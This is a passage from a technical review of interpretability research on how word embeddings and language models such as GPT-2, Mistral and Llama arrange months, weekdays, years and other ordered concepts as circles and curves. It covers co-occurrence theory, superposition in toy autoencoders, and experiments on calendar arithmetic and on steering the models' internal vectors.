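The first circle accounts for more than half of the spread, so a plot of the first two principal components looks like a plain circle. The higher frequencies appear as ripples when the plot includes more components. In this example the first circle is 1.7 times as large as the second, while the eigenvalues from the Wikipedia sample give a ratio of about 1.5.

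Twelve points are too few to show a curve in detail, so Karkada and colleagues also treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The 365 dates traced the curves the theory predicts.

An exponential curve makes the power fall steadily as the frequency rises, so it can't produce the isolated peaks that number embeddings have at periods of 2, 5 and 10. In this theory, peaks would appear only if numbers ten apart co-occurred more often than numbers nine apart, or if the symmetry didn't hold, for example because people prefer round numbers.

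### Years don't wrap around

Years form a line rather than a circle, so 1700 and 2020 are at opposite ends. Co-occurrence can still depend only on the distance between two years, but the co-occurrence matrix is no longer circulant, so its eigenvectors are not waves with a whole number of cycles.

For an exponential curve, Karkada and colleagues found the new eigenvectors exactly. They replace the list with a continuous line from −1 to 1 and the matrix with an integral. The exponential has the special property that combining it with its own second derivative gives zero everywhere except at distance zero. This turns the integral into the equation for a vibrating string:

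φ″(x) = −k²φ(x) + constant

The solutions are sine waves and cosine waves, with the cosine waves shifted to average zero. Their amplitudes again follow √(2s/(1 + s²k²)), with k in place of πn. The two ends of the list determine which values of k are possible, much as the fixed ends of a string determine its notes. For sine waves, k must satisfy tan k = −sk.

With s = 0.5, the exponential would fall to 37% after 80 years if the list were the years 1700 to 2020. At this value of s, the first four waves complete 0.73, 1.11, 1.62 and 2.06 cycles over the list. The first wave rises through most of the period and turns back slightly near the ends, while the second peaks in the middle. Plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe-shaped curve.

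The year embeddings from Wikipedia follow the predicted curves closely, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that how often they appear with other years doesn't depend only on how far apart the years are.

A linear probe can recover the year from the waves because a straight line can be written as a weighted sum of them. With s = 0.5, the first wave alone accounts for 92% of the variance in the year, and the first and third together account for 98%. The second contributes nothing because it has the same value at equal distances before and after the midpoint. So a successful linear probe for the year doesn't mean that the embeddings have a separate direction for time.

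Karkada and colleagues prove that the best probe's squared error falls at least as fast as about 1/r, where r is the number of principal components it uses. The proof covers lists that wrap around, such as the months, but the error fell similarly for the years 1900 to 2020. When they trained probes on 60 randomly chosen years and tested them on the rest, the test error rose sharply as r approached 60, where a probe has just enough weights to fit every training year exactly. Penalising large weights removed this spike.

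The same approach works for places. If the co-occurrence of two US states depends only on the distance between them, the strongest patterns should vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues had to compute these patterns numerically because states aren't evenly spaced. They found good agreement with word embeddings and with two systems based on language models.

### The circle survives without month pairs

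Word embeddings can place the months on a circle even without data on how often months appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues removed this data from a co-occurrence matrix for the 25,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, which makes the 12-by-12 block of months zero, and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The researchers left May out of the principal component analysis because of its other meaning. The dot products between the new month vectors came close to the original co-occurrence values that had been removed.

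This experiment changed only the entries for pairs of months. Their abstract describes it as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but those sentences still contributed to each month's co-occurrence with other words.

Those other words preserve the circle. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". January and February have similar neighbours, so a model with limited dimensions gives them similar vectors even if the two never appear together. With only 1,000 dimensions, the model has too few to match every entry of M and reproduce the zeros, so it has to keep the strongest patterns, which many words share.

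Karkada and colleagues checked this explanation with much smaller vocabularies. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, again with all month pairs set to chance. The months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not enough. As the researchers added more words to the months, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of added words, and faster with seasonal words than with random ones.

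They also give a model of why the symmetry exists at all. Suppose each seasonal word i has a favourite time of year, tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is largest at zero and averages zero over the year. If the season is the only thing connecting two words, averaging over the year gives

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ). Co-occurrence now depends only on how far apart the two words' seasons are. The first version of the theory had to assume this.

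The model also explains why deleting the month pairs has so little effect. If the peak times of all N seasonal words are evenly spaced, their matrix is circulant, and its largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to N. With 1,200 seasonal words instead of 12, these eigenvalues would be about 100 times larger, but deleting the month pairs would still affect only 144 entries. So for large N, the leading eigenvectors hardly change.

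Karkada and colleagues extend the model to seasonal words that also have yes-or-no attributes, such as gender. If these attributes affect co-occurrence independently of the season, the seasonal waves remain, in directions perpendicular to those of the attributes.

Similarly, the number embeddings that Fu and colleagues studied still partly encode remainders even when a transformer never sees two numbers together.

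### Other symmetries: chords and stars

The circle of months is a special case of a more general result. Storan and colleagues prove that if a group of operations rearranges a set of words without changing how often they occur together, the words' embeddings consist of that group's version of waves, called irreducible representations. The strength of each wave depends on the text.

Their first new example uses 24,374 chords from 371 chorales by Bach. They studied the 24 major and minor triads, and counted two chords as co-occurring only if they were within three places of each other. Music theory has two operations on these triads. Transposition moves a chord up or down by a number of semitones, and inversion turns it upside down, which swaps major and minor.

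If transposition and inversion left chord co-occurrence exactly unchanged, only 19 independent numbers would determine the 24-by-24 matrix, instead of 300. The best matrix of this kind explained 82.2% of the variance in the real one. Requiring only transposition symmetry left 26 free numbers and explained 83.0%, so adding inversion reduced the variance explained by only 0.8 percentage points. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

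The theory predicts two circles of equal size in the same plane, one for major chords and one for minor chords. In the strongest plane, predicted and measured chord vectors had an average cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels. The next two planes reached 0.94 and 0.80.

In the strongest plane, raising a chord by one semitone rotates it by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart, such as C major and G major, are therefore neighbours on the circle, so the embeddings reproduce the circle of fifths that musicians learn. This circle has a Fourier frequency of 5 because the chords are listed in semitone order, and it would have a frequency of 1 if they were listed by fifths.

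The symmetry also reduces the data needed. A symmetric matrix fitted to 12 chorales predicted the embeddings from unseen chorales with an average cosine of 0.892. The unrestricted matrix needed about 50 chorales to do as well.

Storan and colleagues found the same circles, with an average cosine of 0.91, in the third layer of ChordBERT, a transformer with 4.7 million parameters trained on chord sequences. But they estimated the strengths of the patterns from ChordBERT's own vectors instead of from chord counts, so the result shows that these vectors have the expected symmetry, not that co-occurrence produced it.

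The second example is the night sky, whose symmetries are the rotations of a sphere. If the co-occurrence of two stars depends only on the angle between them, their embeddings should consist of spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. The three harmonics that vary most slowly are the coordinates of a point on the sphere, and the next five vary faster.

Other researchers had already found that large language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the data and found the faster harmonics too, in roughly the predicted order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the average cosine with the true positions was 0.92 for the three slowest harmonics and 0.73 for the next five. Random assignments to positions gave 0.12 and 0.17.

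The evidence from text is weaker here. The researchers searched 24 old astronomy books for ones in which nearby objects tended to co-occur. Four passed their test, with 131,000 tokens in total. The average cosine for the slowest harmonics in these books was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for random assignments. In simulations of perfectly symmetric text, samples of this size usually did no better, and matching the language model took 32 to 64 times as much text. But in their 17-million-token Wikipedia sample, co-occurrence had almost no relation to position in the sky, partly because names such as "peacock" usually refer to something else. Nobody has shown that a language model learned the sphere from text like these four books, though it could have.

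Storan and colleagues acknowledge that not every family of words has a symmetry like this. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* applies the same kind of analysis to a tree of categories. There, the strongest eigenvectors separate broad categories, and the weaker ones separate their subcategories.

### From word embeddings to language models

All these proofs concern word embedding models. Transformers use word order and longer contexts as well as word pairs, and no one has proved that they must learn the same vectors. The argument for applying the theory to transformers depends on how well its predictions match what they learn.

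Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. They found both the circle of months and the open curve of years, but they looked in the residual stream after prompts such as "The month of the year is January", not in the embedding table. The embedding table has no vectors for whole years such as 1776, because Gemma splits a year into separate digits. This splitting also makes the vectors for years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, more similar than the theory predicts.

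Context can also correct a shape that co-occurrence distorts. When Gemma received only the names of the months, May stayed out of place in every layer, but with the full prompt, this distortion faded through the layers. A theory that gives each word one fixed vector can't describe this change.

Co-occurrence also predicts the later layers less well than the model's average attention does, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026). Adler and colleagues measured how much each token attends to every other token on average over a large body of text, then used these averages and the input embeddings to predict each token's mean vector at every layer, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. But average attention was strongly correlated with co-occurrence, which they suggest is why word pairs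 seem to have so much influence on the geometry of real models.

The theory predicts where the words lie, but the smooth curve through them may not represent anything in a language model. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekday vectors in Llama 3.1 8B form seven separate clusters around a circle, with almost nothing between them.

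## What happens when related words share too few dimensions?

The co-occurrence explanation of the month circle doesn't involve superposition. Mendel (2024) argued in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that superposition alone couldn't explain such circles. If features overlap only because they outnumber the dimensions, it shouldn't matter which ones overlap, so this wouldn't explain why December lies between November and January.

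In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues trained a toy autoencoder on real text and found that when related words have to share dimensions, their overlaps can make each word easier to recover. The autoencoder then arranges the words according to their correlations, which puts the months in a circle.

### Why the standard toy model has no calendar order

In the basic toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the features are independent. If they are also equally frequent and important, swapping two of them leaves the loss unchanged. Twelve points on a ring can be arranged in 19,958,400 orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same order. All of these orders have the same loss, so the twelve months would fall into calendar order only by chance, with a probability of about one in 20 million.

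That model is also unlikely to arrange twelve features in a ring, because one active feature would cause large false readings for its neighbours. It usually forms pairs, triangles and pentagons instead, and the features in each shape need not be related.

Elhage and colleagues also tested correlated features. Features that switched on together tended to be at right angles. When there were too few dimensions for that, they pointed in similar directions, and with even fewer dimensions they merged into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. But these were small groups of invented features, and the correlations between words in real text are weaker and much more varied.

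### Ten thousand words in a narrow layer

Prieto and colleagues call their setting bag-of-words superposition. They turn a short stretch of text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into a list of 10,000 entries, one per word in the vocabulary. An entry is 1 if the word occurs in the stretch and 0 if it doesn't. The autoencoder compresses this list into a few hundred numbers and then tries to rebuild it. As in the standard toy model, it uses the same matrix W for both steps, then adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The features are the words, so the researchers know all of them in advance, but the correlations come from real text.

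The rebuilt value for word i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other words. The first term is the signal, which is present only when word i is. The sum is the interference. If words were independent, the interference would be just as high when word i is absent as when it is present, so it could only add noise. But suppose the vectors of words that often occur together have positive overlaps. The interference is then highest in the contexts where word i is most likely to occur, and it pushes the reading towards the right answer. The paper calls this constructive interference.

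"Christmas" is one example. When it was the only word in the list, the network rebuilt it as about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas", the other words brought the reading closer to 1, with "December" and "Day" among the main contributors. The values below are invented to show how this works, apart from the reading of 0.2:

| Words in the list | Signal | Interference | Bias | Reading of "Christmas" |
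|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas | 0.9 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Christmas, December, Day | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| December, Day | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

The negative bias prevents a false reading when "December" and "Day" occur without "Christmas", but it also keeps the reading too low in the rare texts that mention Christmas in an unrelated context. The arrangement of the months also helps. Their vectors point in all directions around a circle, so their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel when all the months are present, while "December" alone makes a clear positive contribution.

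Rarer words depend even more on context. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames each had an R² above 0.5 on validation text but close to zero when they were the only word in the list. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context improved the reading in every validation sample that contained it.

### Why weight decay favours sharing

The network can deal with crowding either by filtering out interference with the ReLU and the bias, as in the pentagon, or by projecting the list onto the first few principal components of the word lists. The two methods differ in how large the weights have to be.

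Filtering requires a bias of zero or below, so a word that is reconstructed as 1 when it appears alone must have a vector with a squared length of at least 1. For n such words, the squared lengths add up to at least n. In a projection onto m dimensions, the matrix WᵀW has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so the squared lengths of all the word vectors add up to exactly m. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the total is at least 10,000 for filtering and 200 for projection. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours projection.

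The weakness of projection is that it leaves an average squared length of only 0.02, so a typical word would hardly register by itself and would need related words to raise its reading. Liu and colleagues studied independent features and found that strong weight decay shrank the rare ones to zero. Correlated features can instead have short vectors along directions they share with related features.

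### Twelve features on a calendar

Prieto and colleagues also built an artificial data set with twelve features that stand for the months. For each example they picked a month and blurred its position slightly. Each feature then switched on with probability

1 / (1 + e^(2 − 5 cos Δ))

where Δ is its angle from the chosen position on the calendar circle. This is 0.95 for the chosen month, 0.91 for its neighbours, 0.62 two months away and 0.12 three months away. About four of the twelve features are on in a typical example, far more than the number of months in a short stretch of text.

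With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network kept the features in a circle, as a purely linear network would. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposed pairs. With twelve, every feature could have its own direction, and the structure disappeared.

A rough calculation from these probabilities, ignoring the blur, shows why the change comes at six dimensions. The first two principal components, which form the circle, account for 65% of the variance. The next two add 12 percentage points, and each one after that adds only about 3. Six dimensions are also exactly enough for six opposed pairs. A pair makes errors only when both its features are on, which happens in only 0.5% of examples for features half a year apart.

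| Dimensions | Variance explained by projection | Variance explained by opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 65% (four features left out) |
| 6 | 83% | 98% |

The six pairs have a total squared length of 12, compared with 6 for the projection, so enough weight decay could keep the circle in place for longer.

### Clusters and months in Wikipedia

Width also affected how networks trained on Wikipedia text arranged their word vectors. With 200 dimensions, the vectors formed clear clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back. A cluster of science words contained smaller clusters for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology.

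A word can belong to such a cluster even if the network represents it poorly. Words with an R² below 0.3 still lay close to words with related meanings. The network had learned which words they tend to occur with before it had the capacity to record whether each one was present.

The months formed a circle in calendar order in the principal components of the data and in those of the learned vectors. A third component added a ripple to the circle, as the co-occurrence theory predicts. The researchers also found a circle of weekdays in networks trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

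They then trained a linear decoder, without a ReLU, to read the months from the middle layer. It reached an R² of 0.98, although no two month vectors were at right angles. This meets the paper's definition of linear superposition, in which each feature overlaps with at least one other and a linear decoder can recover it. Overlapping features that only a nonlinear decoder can recover are in nonlinear superposition.

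As Shi and colleagues point out, the definition doesn't require the overlapping features to outnumber the dimensions, and here there are only twelve months in a layer with hundreds of dimensions. The high R² also shows that the months can't all lie in the plane of the circle. Whether a short text mentions March is only weakly related to whether it mentions April, so two numbers couldn't represent which of the twelve months it mentions. The circle is the most visible part of the months' arrangement, which extends into many more dimensions.

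Shi and colleagues show that when n independent features, each with one unit of variance, are stored in m dimensions, even the best linear decoder leaves n − m units of variance unexplained. The average R² is therefore at most m/n, or 8% for 10,000 words in 800 dimensions. Correlations can raise this limit, because the features then vary mostly along fewer directions.

In one network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition, with a threshold of 0.5 for recovery. That is 5.7 recoverable words per dimension, but only 0.65 counting just the linear ones, so recovering most of the words still depended on the ReLU. Comparing the same word with and without its context gives better evidence that correlations helped. The count of 522 doesn't prove it, since 800 dimensions could give as many as 1,600 independent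 features an R² of 0.5.

Groups of words lose their structure at different widths. As the middle layer grew, the months moved to nearly right angles with one another while the first ten Roman numerals were still arranged in order. Longer stretches of text instead strengthened the shared structure, and a linear decoder could then reproduce more of the network's output.

### When overlap helps and when it doesn't

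Shi and colleagues stress that the arrangement of features depends on the training objective as well as on correlation. They cite a calculation by Tom McGrath in which two independent features in one dimension end up pointing the same way when both are usually active and the network has no bias. The network then reads each feature as roughly the average of the two, which is a better guess than zero.

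Nor does a positive overlap always improve a reconstruction. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interference between two features as

overlap × (share of inputs with both active) × (average product of their strengths when both are active)

A positive value means that the two features' contributions partly reinforce each other and make the reconstructed vector longer. Costa and Tolooshams call this constructive but warn that the sign doesn't show whether the reconstruction became more accurate. The "Christmas" and "Beatles" results do measure accuracy, because they compare the reconstructions with the correct values.

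Costa and Tolooshams applied their measure to sparse autoencoders trained on the internal vectors of Pythia-160M. When an autoencoder used the same vectors for reading and writing, fixed their length at 1 and had no bias, training pushed the vectors of features that were active together towards right angles. Adding a bias or letting the lengths vary allowed positive overlaps to remain. The bag-of-words network has a bias and variable lengths, and the bias keeps it from predicting "Christmas" for every text about December. The comparison is only suggestive, because sparse autoencoders have a wide middle layer and the bag-of-words network has a narrow one.

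### Features that code a presence and features that code a value

Networks trained on modular addition also develop circles, but their training data contain no correlations to copy, since each pair of numbers appears only once. To explain these circles, Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether the current word is "cat". A value-coding feature is a quantity that a linear map can read off, such as a city's longitude or the cosine of an angle. A network that stores both the cosine and the sine of an angle will have a circle whether or not it is short of dimensions.

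This was tested on two tasks. The first was addition modulo 113, using 100-dimensional number embeddings and an MLP. In the second, a network received two of the 1,000 largest US cities and had to say which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. A linear probe trained on some of the city embeddings predicted the coordinates of the other cities with an R² of 0.98.

The researchers then split the embedding space into the directions that carried the values (sines and cosines, or map coordinates) and all the rest, which made up over 90% of the dimensions:

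| Part of the embeddings kept | Accuracy on modular addition | Accuracy on city directions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 97.94% |
| Only the value directions | 93.99% | 93.16% |
| Everything except the value directions | 3.11% | 22.43% |

Both networks therefore relied mainly on the values. Strengthening a feature that encodes a value also has a different effect from strengthening one that encodes presence. Doubling the vector for "cat" could mean more evidence for a cat, but doubling a cosine of 0.4 gives the cosine of a different angle, and doubling 0.8 gives 1.6, which is too large to be a cosine.

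A linear probe can't show whether a model uses the geometry to compute or whether the geometry only reflects co-occurrence, because a probe can read values in both cases. For example, it can read years from the vectors of Karkada and colleagues, which co-occurrence alone has shaped. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the geometry matches the correlations in the training data. This works for modular addition, where the data has no such correlations. Months are correlated in ordinary text, but a model might also use their circle to work out what comes three months after November, so a match wouldn't rule out computation.

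*Spectral Superposition* (2026) emphasizes such uses. It distinguishes incidental from structural interference, and suggests that weekdays may share a subspace because a model needs to represent their order. Prieto and colleagues allow that one vector could serve both purposes. For instance, a city's vector could identify the city and also contain its coordinates.

### From word lists to language models

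The bag-of-words network only has to reconstruct its input, which contains no word order, and it never predicts a next word. A circle of months can form in this network even though its task doesn't require calendar arithmetic. This doesn't rule out that a language model uses its own circle of months.

It also handles many words at once, while a token embedding represents only one, so "December" can't make "Christmas" easier to decode in the embedding table. Constructive interference between words could arise only later, in a residual stream that combines information from several tokens, or at the output, where one vector has to give high scores to several plausible next words. If the model uses the same weights for its input and output embeddings, training pressure at the output would also shape the input embeddings.

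The researchers also trained a small transformer with 768 dimensions and tied weights, and it too developed semantic clusters and a circle of months. But its task was to report which of 16,000 words had appeared so far in the text, which again amounts to compressing a list of words.

The effect of width may be easier to test in real language models. In the autoencoder, the circle disappears once the months have enough dimensions, but in the co-occurrence theory it remains however many dimensions there are, because the dot products between month vectors have to match the co-occurrence matrix. Training otherwise identical language models at several widths would show whether they behave like the autoencoder or as the theory predicts, although even the widest model might have too few dimensions for all its features.

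## Does a model compute with its circles of weekdays and months?

Word co-occurrence alone can produce a circle of months, so finding one in a language model doesn't show that the model uses it for calendar arithmetic. Three claims about these circles need separate evidence. The first is that the vectors for the weekdays or months lie on a circle in calendar order. The second is that the circle is continuous, so that a point between Monday and Tuesday has a meaning, such as late on Monday. The third is that the model computes with the circle, for example by rotating Monday's vector two-sevenths of a full turn to reach Wednesday. A model could do this with only seven separate points, so computation doesn't require a continuous circle.

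### Features that need more than one dimension

The toy models of superposition give each feature one direction and one strength, but a position on a circle takes two numbers. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore define a feature as a function that assigns a vector of one or more numbers to some inputs and is inactive on the rest. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

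- The two groups are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The feature is a mixture of two sets of points that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one of the sets. Their example is dog breeds, where each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible. Knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are not independent under any rotation of the circle. No straight line contains more than two of the points.

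Seven isolated points are a less clear case. A line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the data, so under a strict reading of the definition they are a mixture. In practice, Engels and colleagues (2025) use two scores. The separability index is the minimum mutual information between the two coordinates, in bits, over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. In the published version of their paper, the values for the weekday vectors in GPT-2 are 0.95 bits and 48%. Engels and colleagues note that a continuous circle would have a lower mixture index.

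They also revise the superposition hypothesis, so that the model's vector x is a sum of features that can each have several dimensions:

x = Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ(t)

where t is the input text, fᵢ(t) is a short vector and the matrix Vᵢ places it in the model's space. Every direction in one feature's subspace is nearly at right angles to every direction in another's. The weekday circle would have a plane of its own, and the model could still hold more features than it has dimensions.

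Engels and colleagues prove that the number of such features can still grow exponentially with the model's width. The exponent in their lower bound shrinks with the square of the features' dimension, so it is a quarter as large for planes as for single directions. Their upper bound is far higher, so we don't know how many fewer features a model can fit when it uses planes.

### Finding circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

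Engels and colleagues looked for these features with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder could describe a plane with two latents, but both would have to be active for nearly every point, which training penalises. A large autoencoder should instead learn many directions spread around the circle. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, so clustering the latents by cosine similarity should put the whole circle in one cluster. This worked on artificial data with two circles in ten dimensions.

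In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the researchers sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters and rebuilt the model's vectors from one cluster at a time. They inspected about half of the clusters by eye and found three with items arranged in the right order around a circle. One contained the weekdays, another the months and the third the years of the twentieth century. When the researchers ranked all the clusters by a combination of the two scores, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. With another way of combining the scores, the months dropped to 105th.

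The same search in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, with 65,536 latents, found only the weekdays and months among the roughly 2,000 clusters the researchers inspected. They don't know whether this is because most features have a single dimension, because features with several dimensions are hard to recognise, or because the clustering misses them.

### Moving Monday to Thursday

To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked them to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is":

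| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would give about 7 correct answers for weekdays and 12 for months. GPT-2 has both circles but can't do the arithmetic, so having a circle isn't enough for a model to do it.

For Llama and Mistral, the researchers changed the day directly in the model's vector at the word "Monday". They found the plane in which the days come closest to a circle, moved the vector's position in that plane from Monday's to, say, Thursday's, and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the prompts. This removed any other record of the original day at that word and layer.

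In early layers, the change had almost as much effect as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about Thursday. At layer 8 of Mistral, it left the answer for the new day with a score 2.58 higher, on average, than the original answer. The plane from the autoencoder cluster, which the researchers had found without any arithmetic questions, gave a smaller lead of 2.01 there but worked better in other layers. At layer 6, it gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted plane from layer 8 left the two scores about equal.

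Engels and colleagues also placed the point at many other positions inside and outside the circle. The answer depended mainly on the angle.

These results show that the models read the day from the circle, but not how they then do the addition. Moving the point to Thursday would have the same effect even if a model turned each day into a number or looked up the answer in a table.

### Six plus August is fourteen

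*Arithmetic in the Wild* traces the addition step in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It doesn't get the answer by turning August halfway round a circle of twelve months.

The researchers looked for the layer where the model combines the month with the offset (the number of months to add). They trained a method to find small subspaces where swapping the contents between two prompts would change one part of the question. Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, they could swap the month alone with 93% success and the offset alone with 98%. After that MLP, swapping the month mostly failed, but they could swap the answer with 85% success. The MLP therefore does much of the combining. Using probes, they found no reliable circle of answers at the last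 token until layers 22 to 25.

The clearest evidence for ordinary addition comes from moving the contents of these subspaces between tasks. When the researchers moved them from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the model's answer became 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in more than 60% of cases. The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so a circle with period 12 would put them at the same point, but they gave different numbers in this test. Moving the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months also made the model answer "February".

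Like the number helix, the sums have circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The study identifies 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, that write most strongly to the directions for the sum. Each contributes to a circle with one particular period. For 18 + 4, for example, the neurons with period 5 add up to a vector that points to 2, the remainder of 22 after division by 5. The researchers switched off these 28 neurons, and then all the other neurons in the same MLP:

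| Task | Unchanged model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |

The table covers offsets of up to one full cycle, such as 12 months. The same neurons matter for all four tasks, as we would expect if the model reuses its ordinary addition.

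Other parts of the account are less settled. To change the model's answers through the number circles alone, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and even that mostly failed for some questions. It is also unclear which number the model gives to each weekday. Moving sums between weekday and addition prompts worked if Monday counted as 5, but changing the circles worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers say they can't explain the difference.

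They also point out that Llama 3.1 8B has trouble passing the end of the year. With offsets of up to 24 months, it was always right when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. If the model computed by rotating around a circle, the step from December to January should be no harder than any other. But in the tests by Engels and colleagues, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 77 of the 78 questions that passed the end of the year. For the same range of offsets, the overall accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B implies about 52 of 78. This comparison is rough because the questions were worded differently and Engels and colleagues considered only the names of months as possible answers.

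The two studies are compatible if the model reads the starting month from a circle, adds in base 10 and then places the answer on another circle. Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer in a late layer of Mistral, after subtracting everything that depended on the starting day alone or the offset alone. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* covers only one model, so Mistral may add in another way. The study also doesn't explain how the model converts 14 to February, and the model could still use the circle of months for that step.

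### A ring or seven spokes?

Two studies suggest that the circle of weekdays is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that in layer 30 of Mistral, "very early" moved a day's vector towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

The other study, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), fitted a smooth curve through the average vectors for the seven days in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, then moved the model's vector along it. The model's most likely answer went through the days in order. Along a straight line between two days, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along a matching curve of the model's output probabilities, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances. For months, the correlations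 were 0.89 and 0.53.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in the same model but changed the vector at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output then moved in steps, hardly changing while the vector was near a day and changing quickly between days. Their explanation is that layer 28 is close to the output, so a smooth change in the vector leads almost directly to a smooth change in the scores, while after layer 2 many more layers can amplify some differences and suppress others.

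They then measured how sensitive the model is at each point around the ring. Earlier studies had found that the vectors a model produces from ordinary text tend to lie in stable regions, where a small push has little effect on later layers. Gupta and colleagues calculated how much a tiny push at layer 2 changes the vector at layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the stable regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them:

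| Model | Push along the ring | Push in any direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The contrast is large only for pushes along the ring, and in GPT-2 XL it is modest even then.

The tests with time of day are easier to interpret. If the ring represented continuous time, each day would span a seventh of the circle, or about 51 degrees, and midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon. Gupta and colleagues tested Llama on sentences containing a day and a clock time. The time moved the day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Early and late times moved it in the expected directions, but phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of a similar size.

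They also changed the day's vector in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance in a direction that isn't along the ring but separates early times from late ones shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents time of day at the word "Wednesday", but in directions other than the ring's.

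Uncertainty between two days doesn't put the vector in the gaps between days either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector moved towards the centre of the ring as the two days became equally likely, but it stayed near the line from the centre to one of them. For days two apart, its distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius.

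In ordinary web text, the vectors for any one day were scattered by about 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. To remove this shift, Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days in turn at the end of the same text and subtracted the average of the seven vectors. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 of the radius and left seven distinct clusters.

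Gupta and colleagues mention several limits. Weekdays are discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might give a different result. The scores of the weekday names contribute much, but not all, of the sensitivity pattern. The high sensitivity between days could also depend on how the researchers drew the curve, and low sensitivity may not reliably mark the vectors that a model normally produces.

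Their tests also used only the names of the seven days. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues had found that "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. The gaps between days or months can therefore contain meaningful points, although "weekend" could be an eighth separate state.

### How sparse autoencoders divide up a curve

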